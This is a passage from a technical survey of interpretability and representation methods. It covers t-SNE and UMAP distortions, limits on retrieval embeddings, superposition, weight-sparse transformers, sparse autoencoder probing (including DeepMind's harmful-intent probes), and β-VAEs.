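where Z is the sum of the same expression over all pairs. t-SNE moves the dots to make Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ) as small as it can.

If two close neighbours are far apart on the map, Pᵢⱼ is much larger than Qᵢⱼ, which adds a large penalty to the sum. For two items from different clusters, Pᵢⱼ is almost zero, so the pair adds almost nothing to the sum whether they are 20 or 200 units apart on the map. The distances between clusters on such a map therefore mean little. The map also loses information about density, because every item has its own width. If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another, its widths are about ten times as large and its shares are the same, so both clusters appear about the same size.

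UMAP also starts from each item's nearest neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues compare both methods to a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all dots repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are tighter.

How distinct the clusters look is also unreliable. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use the fact that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. In the formula for p(j|i), this multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose items are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to 100.005 and 100.045. These are almost equal, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same maps. Bergam and colleagues prove that every map t-SNE can produce is also a possible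 map of some almost equidistant dataset. They also prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, however far away it is in the data.

The map of the almost equidistant data still groups the right items, because adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change which items are nearest to which. Independent noise in many dimensions also adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE's insensitivity to added constants helps it find clusters that noise has nearly hidden. But a viewer can't tell from the map how distinct the clusters were in the original data.

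A flat map can't always preserve even which items are neighbours. On it, a dot can have at most five neighbours within a given distance if they must all be farther than that from one another, but a general article may resemble fifty specialised ones that have nothing in common. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (2025) that for nearly all possible patterns of neighbours among n items, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and others far grows at least as fast as log n. But most possible patterns look random, and real data may be easier to draw.

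### The dispute over maps of cells

Biologists use these maps to view single-cell data, which record how active thousands of genes are in each of thousands of cells. The 2019 tutorial *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* recommended UMAP for exploring such data when researchers have no particular question in mind. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter argued that the maps distort the data so much that they hinder exploration.

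They first compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data. On average, fewer than 14 were the same. They then ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the gene data. They also found over 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells that were almost equidistant in the gene data, with the cells close together in some groups and far apart in others. On the map, the two kinds of group looked alike, and the ratio between the largest and smallest distance in a group was 4 to 200 times greater.

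Geometry alone doesn't force this much distortion on a small group. Eight dots, with seven on a regular heptagon and one at its center, have a ratio of only 2.25 between their largest and smallest distances. A map of thousands of cells can't arrange every group this well, but much of the distortion probably arises because t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve distances. Chari and Pachter also state that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20 percent would take at least 1,842 dimensions. That number matches the formula 8·ln(n)/ε², which gives a number of dimensions that is always enough, so fewer might do.

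Some of the distortions would change a scientist's conclusions. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells using two competing methods, each of which should mix cells from both sets. Both methods mixed the cells about equally well in the gene data, but on the UMAP maps one seemed to have mixed them thoroughly and the other hardly at all.

Their best-known argument uses a program that arranges cells in any shape the user likes, such as an elephant. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, on two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types.

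Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't meant to preserve. They instead measured how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map belonged to its own type. Accuracy on this measure was above 90 percent for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, and below 62 percent for the elephant and a two-dimensional PCA map. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which might favour methods that show clusters, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion.

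Lause and colleagues also confirmed that the maps lose most of a cell's nearest neighbours. t-SNE and UMAP kept between 15 and 40 percent of the ten nearest, and the other methods kept under 5 percent. So the cells next to a given cell on the map are usually of the same type, but usually not the ones most similar to it. The maps are good enough for noticing a group of cells, but not for finding the past case most like a new patient's.

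The two teams still disagree about how much information the maps lose. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours predicted its type less well on the map than in higher-dimensional representations. Lause and colleagues found that neighbours on the map predicted it at least about as well as neighbours in the gene data. The teams used partly different datasets and different numbers of neighbours (50 and 10). Neither team recommends calculating anything from positions on the map.

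De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, give the same advice in their twenty recommendations. They tell researchers to compare several kinds of map, to test any pattern in the original data, and to remove tick marks from the axes, because ticks suggest that distances can be measured. In their example from human genetics, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two, so the map makes populations look more separate than they are.

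*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that scientists often use these maps to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore, in ways that may produce spurious findings. People prefer maps with well-separated groups, according to research that de Bodt and colleagues cite, so choosing the clearest-looking map would favour exaggerated clusters. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (March 2026) presents software that shows viewers the distortion in a map.

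### How many dimensions a search system needs

A flat map is not enough for a search system. Suppose the system answered each query by choosing a location on the map and returning the two nearest dots. Lines drawn between dots that can be returned together would never cross, so 100 dots allow at most 294 such lines. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so the system could return at most 6 percent of them.

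Actual systems represent each document and each query as a vector of length 1 and return the k documents with the highest dot product with the query. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how many dimensions this takes if every set of k documents is to be the answer to some query. They require a margin γ, meaning that every document in the set scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. If n documents in d dimensions allow this for all sets, then

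C(n,k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and so d ≥ log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof is another packing argument. Let u and u′ be the queries for two different sets, v a document that is only in the first set, and v′ a document that is only in the second. The margin gives u·(v − v′) ≥ 2γ and u′·(v′ − v) ≥ 2γ, which add to (u − u′)·(v − v′) ≥ 4γ. Since v and v′ are at most 2 apart, u and u′ are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ of them.

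With a margin of 0.1 and a million documents, an embedding needs at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any pair of documents, at least 425 to return any set of 100, and at least 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

Weller and colleagues then tested how many documents vectors of a given size can handle in practice. Without using any text, they adjusted the vectors directly until every pair of documents was the top two results for its own query, and they added documents until this failed. For 100 documents they needed more than 18 dimensions, although the theorem requires only 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for about 4 million documents.

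They also wrote a plain-language test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents listing what invented people like, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. The best embedding models struggled to get a fifth of the correct documents into their first 100 results. On a version with only 46 documents, no embedding model got 60 percent of the correct documents into its first two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 documents together with the queries, answered every query correctly.

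A shortage of dimensions can't explain the result on 46 documents, because directly adjusted vectors solve that version with 12 dimensions and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes search models' systematic failures to find certain things as instances of limits like the one in the theorem, but LIMIT suggests that training may be at fault in such cases too. BM25, an older keyword method with one dimension for each word, came close to a perfect score on the full test. People can easily read its dimensions, but when Weller and colleagues replaced words in the small version with synonyms, its score fell by 89 percent and most embedding models scored higher.

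Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* If any positive margin will do, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for sets of k documents, however large the collection. Five dimensions are therefore enough for pairs, but with 100 documents their construction guarantees a margin of less than a billionth, which a tiny error would erase. The best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), and getting close to it takes a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(n/k), where n is the number of documents in the collection. This number grows slowly as the collection grows, which helps to explain why search with about a thousand dimensions works so well. Bangachev and colleagues also repeated Weller and colleagues' experiment with directly adjusted vectors, using a different loss, and succeeded with far fewer dimensions, so the earlier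 estimates partly reflect the training method.

### A few dozen dimensions that people can name

An embedding with a few dozen dimensions, rather than two or thousands, might suit both the task and the people inspecting it, provided they can read the dimensions one at a time. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, built such embeddings from odd-one-out choices. For people, they used 4.7 million choices about the objects in THINGS. For VGG-16, an image classifier, they simulated 20 million choices by pairing the two images of every three that had the highest dot product in a late layer and taking the third as the odd one out.

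They then fitted an embedding to each set of choices, starting with 150 dimensions. No value could be negative, so one dimension couldn't cancel another, and a penalty pushed most values to zero. After they removed dimensions that applied to hardly any objects, 68 remained for people and 70 for the network. Twelve people looked at images with high and moderate values on each of the network's dimensions and suggested names, such as "food-related", "round" or "green". Expert raters found only 9 percent of the network's dimensions unclear in nature, and 7 percent of those for people. The dimensions for people mostly concerned what things are, while more of the network's concerned how things look.

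The 70 dimensions captured 84 percent of the variation in similarity between images in the network's 4,096-dimensional layer. The embedding describes which images the network represents as similar, but the network doesn't use it to compute its output. Mahner and colleagues could predict each of the 70 dimensions well from the layer, but this doesn't mean that the layer could be recovered from the 70. Like the naive linear map fitted to human choices, the embedding could easily lose a direction that the classifier needs to separate two breeds of terrier.

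The names can also be misleading. The usual checks, heatmaps and computer-generated images, seemed to confirm them, but a comparison with the matching dimensions for people revealed differences. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh, so someone who relied on the name would misjudge those images.

### Why the largest components can mislead

A summary that captures most of the variation can still leave out something the model relies on. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, discuss experiments first reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). In one, a small network was trained to output two features of a list of binary values, an easy one that was a weighted sum of the inputs and a hard one that was a complicated combination of them. The network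 learned to output both perfectly, even for new inputs. Yet in its last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard feature for about 5 percent.

The output head can use both features equally well because it can give a large weight to a direction in which the activations vary little. A person looking at a PCA map of this layer can't reweight directions this way, and sees clear clusters for the easy feature but no trace of the hard one. Other displays based on distance have a similar problem, because a feature's share of the average squared distance between inputs equals its share of the variance. An embedding that captures 84 percent of a network's similarities could therefore miss a feature like this entirely.

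Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons for the imbalance. First, networks usually learn simple features before complicated ones, and the features learned first take up more of the representation. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Second, a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways that produce different activations, which spreads the feature over more directions. Features that are more common in the training data also take up more of the representation, so a feature's share partly reflects training history rather than how much the feature matters to the output.

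The imbalance can also distort comparisons between models. By a standard measure of similarity, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Someone using this measure to check whether a new model works like a familiar one could miss a hard feature that only the new model has learned.

Looking at the small components instead doesn't solve the problem, because most of them are noise and only two directions in this layer affect the network's answers. A linear probe would find the hard feature immediately, but only if someone already suspected it was there. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend studying a model's behaviour as fully as possible alongside its representation. In this experiment, that would reveal a set of correct answers that the visible clusters can't explain.

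## Sparse networks and sparse readouts of dense ones

The small network in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment had only two features to represent, and one was still hard to see. A language model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions. It can do so by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, but a single activation then no longer represents a single feature. One remedy is to train a network in which nearly all connections are zero, which limits how freely it can mix features. Such a network is a shared representation. Another remedy is to leave the network unchanged and train a separate inspection head to disentangle its features.

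### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions but the task needs three features, each either on (1) or off (0). The network can assign them directions 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations for an input are the sum of the directions of the features that are on. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with 0.

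| Features that are on | Activations | Dot products | After cutting negatives to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is on, it is recovered exactly, because its overlap with the others is negative and the cut removes negative values. When two are on, each reduces the other by 0.5. When all three are on, they cancel out.

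If each feature is on 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ of cases, or about 0.7 percent. The packed network's squared error, summed over the three features, averages about 0.004 per input. A network that gave two features their own axes and left out the third would average 0.05, nearly 13 times as much. Packing reduces the error only when features are rare. If each were on half the time, the packed network's error would be 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the other network.

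The same choice arises in larger networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a model of this kind with n features and m dimensions. The network can represent up to m features in perpendicular directions, without overlap. Beyond that, it may represent some of the remaining features in superposition and leave out the others, or it may represent all n.

Packing is confusing for a reader even when features are rare. The first activation is 1 when feature 1 is on and −0.5 when either of the others is. If the three features were French text, a closing bracket and a mention of Japan, no sensible name would fit this activation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that neurons in real language models also tend to encode many concepts at once, so studying them one by one doesn't reveal what the model represents.

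### Training a network with few connections

With a third dimension, each of the three features could have its own axis. By the same reasoning, an ordinary dense network may be a compressed approximation of a much larger network with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained such networks directly. They trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

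A neuron with few connections has little room to spread one concept over many activations. To test whether this made the models easier to follow, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They deleted nodes, which are single neurons or channels, by freezing each at its average activation. They measured inspectability by the number of connections left in the circuit. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, which means the two models predicted Python code equally well.

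The circuit that closes a quotation has only 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

1. The first layer of neurons turns the opening quotation mark into two numbers. One, the "quote detector", is positive for either kind of mark. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text, weights each position by its quote detector. Nearly all the weight therefore falls on the opening mark.
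3. The head copies the quote type from that position to the end of the string.
4. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the whole network, few enough for a person to check them all. Some of its nodes, but not all, can be translated into ordinary Python code with exactly the same meaning.

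Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes, a harder test of understanding than naming its parts. One of their models detects whether a list is nested inside another by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checking whether the average is above a threshold. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets instead of one.

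These were favourable cases. The researchers picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each. They could only partly interpret the computation for the third task, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Concepts in the more complex circuits were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### What the sparse models cost

The sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Comparing models with the same loss leaves this out. Part of the reason for the difference is that graphics chips are built for dense blocks of numbers. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues argue that even chips made for sparse networks could not match the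 efficiency of dense computation, because sending each weight separately to the right place takes up space on the chip. They expect that models of this type will never reach the ability of the best dense ones.

Their experiments map the trade-off frontier between pretraining loss and circuit size. Setting more weights to zero, with the total number of weights fixed, made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better, since the same connections could spread over more neurons. So there is a trade-off at any given model size, but a larger model shifts the whole frontier. Training on more text lowered the loss and generally made the circuits larger, much as further training made ResNet-50 more accurate but its units harder to recognise.

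How far this approach scales is unclear. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than leading language models have. Others are trying to reduce the compute needed. The code released with *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trains such models about three times faster, but that is a small gain when sparse training takes 100 times more compute. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a sparse model by breaking the weights of a finished dense model into sparse parts.

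### Are the small circuits the ones the model uses?

Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one, and on the third only some of them did. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but several checks suggested they were not faithful.

One check used a nonsense task in which the pruned model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which the original model had no reason to do. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Deleting a node changes what the remaining nodes receive, so a search through many possible deletions can assemble a circuit that the original model did not contain. Drori also found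 nodes whose meaning changed after pruning. One responded to men's names in the original model and to women's names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one.

Another check used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must usually have relied on the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 found a circuit with a low enough loss. Many of those circuits almost always failed when the genders matched, so someone who inspected one would have formed a clear but wrong account of the model.

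Drori deleted nodes by setting them to zero. This gives smaller circuits than fixing the nodes at their average values, but the circuits may be less faithful. Gao and colleagues used averages. They also confirmed that removing a circuit from the full model badly damages its performance on the task, so the model does rely on these circuits. Their figure of 16 is less certain, because it partly reflects how easily a search can build a small circuit from each kind of network. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a pruning method that finds only faithful circuits. Drori's objection is about the search, so it doesn't settle whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

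### Describing one weight at a time

In a more recent experiment, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026) avoided the search by setting only one weight to zero. They recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and a language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

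To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule holds, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule holds leaves the loss 0.0001 too high, that recovers 90 percent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0008 too high, that recovers 20 percent. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. Without the limit on positions, a rule that always holds would get a perfect score.

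The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights with a rule that passes. The last column counts only weights whose rule passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

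The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of weights that can be reliably described is about six times as high in the sparse one. Python code may be easier to describe than stories or web pages, so the first and last rows may exaggerate the effect of sparsity. Swapping the language model changed the percentages by up to 30 points, but the four models always came out in the same order.

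The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. They also rarely use more than two or three neighbouring words, so a weight that tracks whether a quotation is still open would count as unexplained. Some weights may lack a description for this reason, but 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable one. Where the method works, it can give more detail than a label on a neuron. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

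### Sparse autoencoders

Since weight-sparse models are so expensive, most researchers who want to find features work with dense ones. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, the same kind of network that Colin and colleagues used to find features in vision models. It takes the activations x of one layer, converts them into a longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list. Peng and colleagues give its loss as

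L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second pushes entries of z towards zero. Some versions replace the second term with a rule that keeps only the K largest entries. The idea is that a large collection of texts involves a great many concepts but any one sentence involves few. After training, a language model usually names each entry of z by comparing texts on which it is high with texts on which it is low.

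The rebuilt activations are never exact, partly because of the loss. For an activation of length a along a single feature's direction, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, where z is the entry for that feature. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 is rebuilt as 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 disappears. Keeping only the K largest entries avoids this shrinkage but drops the rest. Either way, the SAE reduces its loss most by rebuilding whatever varies most. A feature that varies little, like the hard one in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, could be among the first dropped.

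An SAE can find a sparse set of active features in a dense model, but it doesn't make the connections between those features sparse. In the three-feature example, reading back one feature picks up −0.5 from each of the others. The task doesn't require these connections, which exist only because the features share space. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls them interference weights and explains that weight-sparse training is a straightforward way to be sure there are none, though it "comes at a terrible cost". According to Gao and colleagues, circuits assembled from SAE features can have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections.

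The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists other faults of SAEs: features that never fire, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. Ordinary neurons may also be less entangled than SAE research assumes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as an SAE provides, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons.

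### Do sparse autoencoders help with detection?

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of those features should need less data and make fewer silly mistakes than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They ran each text through Google's language model Gemma-2-9B and took its activations at the last word.

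An SAE probe used only the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines were five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression (a linear probe). The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A fair comparison has to avoid picking winners after the fact. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined someone who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and is then judged on fresh test data. They asked whether that person would do better with SAE probes among the options. With plentiful, balanced data, the person would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions and done slightly worse overall. The harder conditions, where SAEs should have had an edge,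 went no better:

- **Scarce data.** With anywhere from 2 to 1,024 training examples, SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain.
- **Class imbalance.** The result was the same when "yes" examples made up anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the data.
- **Label noise.** With up to half the training labels flipped, validation data can't be trusted, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average.
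- **Shift.** On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, the SAE probes often generalised worse.

A readable feature can be misleading. The SAE feature described as "mentions of living rooms" was used alone to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French, because the feature does not fire on the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for the texts it was based on, but it did not mention this limit.

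The SAE probes did better with 128 features than with 16, and better with SAEs that let more features fire at once, but a person would find the shorter lists easier to check. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers conclude that how well an SAE reconstructs activations may be a poor guide to how useful it is.

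Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in chatbot prompts, and tested them on prompts disguised with tricks absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than the probe on raw activations. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of this gap.

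The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations to measure how much information the SAE loses. This lowered the AUC by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. An SAE can therefore appear to lose almost nothing in an ordinary test but still drop information the probe needs when conditions change. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

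Their report also points out a weakness in the usual way of scoring an SAE's readability, averaging over all its features. An SAE could get an excellent average score because thousands of its features each detect one specific pair of words, even if a few unreadable features fire all the time and do nearly all the reconstruction. Weighting each feature by how often it fires would expose the problem.

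### Detection and discovery

In a reply to the DeepMind report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputed what such tests can show. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not lead to better probes, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts does not necessarily generalise better than one that depends on many. Harmful intent, for example, might not be a combination of a few basic ideas. The results would then count against a hope about interpretability in general, rather than against SAEs in particular. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar about their own experiments.

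Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, replied in the same exchange that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. The AUC lost on rebuilt activations partly supports him, since choosing too few features can't explain it. That loss is only part of the case, because several other attempts to use SAEs had also failed. Nanda added that most of the impressive applications were in generating hypotheses and discovering things.

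Peng and colleagues build their argument on this distinction. In detection, someone already knows which concept to look for and can collect labelled examples, so a method trained on those labels is hard to beat. In discovery, the researcher doesn't yet know the concept. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. Unlike a linear probe, an SAE can supply a long list of candidates, such as questions about how to do something or references to protests.

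Both negative studies contain small successes of this kind. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. All the questions in their data were harmless, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They removed this flaw, which also helped the linear probes and so made the comparison somewhat less favourable to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people, but it fired mainly on full stops, which were more common at the end of the ChatGPT texts in that dataset.

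But the second study also weakens the case for using SAEs for discovery. It found punctuation among the words that most strongly activated an ordinary logistic regression probe as well. An SAE splits the evidence into several independent features, whereas a probe gives a single direction, and public libraries of ready-made feature descriptions make SAEs convenient. These advantages may not justify training an SAE to find one dominant flaw in a labelled dataset.

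Marks sees more value in using the method when people know which concept is causing trouble but have no data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier that infers people's jobs from their biographies has learned to rely on gender, and gender and job go together in all the available data. Retraining can't separate the two, but someone who can read the features could switch off those that concern gender. Marks and his colleagues did this with SAE features in an earlier project. Deleting gendered words from the texts later turned out to work well too. He acknowledges that this makes the demonstration less impressive, but there is still reason to try the method on harder cases.

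### Bridges from a sparse twin to a dense model

An SAE describes a dense model's features one layer at a time, while a weight-sparse model has readable connections but is a different model from the dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model. They placed a bridge before each attention or neuron layer, with an encoder f that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder g that converts them back. A bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the parts the sparse model computes with.

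The twin learns to predict text as usual, and three further terms tie it to the dense model. If h_d and h_s are the activations of the dense model and the twin at the same layer, the first term is

‖f(h_d) − h_s‖² / ‖h_s‖² + ‖g(h_s) − h_d‖² / ‖h_d‖²

up to details of how the errors are averaged. It is small when the bridge translates accurately in both directions. But a small error in translation might still change the output a great deal, so the other terms test mixtures of the two models. One runs the dense model up to some layer, crosses the bridge and finishes in the twin, and the other does the reverse. Both penalise any difference between the resulting predictions and those of the original dense model. With L layers there are 2ᴸ ways to combine the two models, so the researchers trained only on mixtures that cross once.

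They then tested whether changing a readable part of the twin would have the expected effect on the dense model. In both tests, they chose a channel by hand from one of the twin's circuits, calculated how its activation differed between two kinds of prompt, and sent that difference across the bridge into the dense model.

In the first test, on the quotation task, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double mark, and the researchers altered the twin's "quote type" channel as if the mark had been single. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second test, the prompt ended in "return True", after which Python code needs a new line. The researchers shifted a channel that distinguishes lines needing a colon at the end, such as "while True". The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues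 interpret the weaker effect as a sign that they had edited only part of what the dense model uses to make the choice.

These tests show that a channel with a readable meaning in the twin corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model in the same way. The dense model may still reach its answer by different steps, since pushing activations along a suitable direction can change an answer regardless of how the model normally computes it. Both models had only four layers, and the tasks were very simple. Gao and colleagues consider it too expensive to build a twin for everything a leading model does, so they propose training one on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

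## Disentangled representations: one number for each factor

A sparse autoencoder describes an input with a long list of features, only a few of which are active. A disentangled representation is a short list of numbers, each tracking one factor of variation (a separate property that differs between inputs). For drawings of a single shape, the factors might be size, colour and position. Changing only the shape's size should change only the number that tracks size.

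Researchers broadly agree on this idea but not on an exact definition. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) list three criteria from earlier work. Each number should depend on only one factor, each factor should occupy only one or a few numbers, and a simple model should be able to recover the factor's value. The second criterion is disputed because one number can't represent some factors well. An angle or the shift of a wave returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so its sine and cosine describe it better than a single number does.

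The usual disentanglement scores compare the representation with the true factors, so they can be used only when those factors are known. According to *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy datasets. One of the most popular is dSprites, a set of small computer-drawn images that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position.

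### How a β-VAE separates factors

Most methods build on the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Like any autoencoder, it compresses an image and rebuilds it, but its encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. With squared error as the measure of reconstruction, the loss is

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + β · Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

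The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each coordinate's distribution and a standard normal one, which has mean 0 and spread 1. It is zero only if every image gets μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the code contains no information about the image. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, while a β-VAE uses a higher value, which increases the penalty for encoding information about the image.

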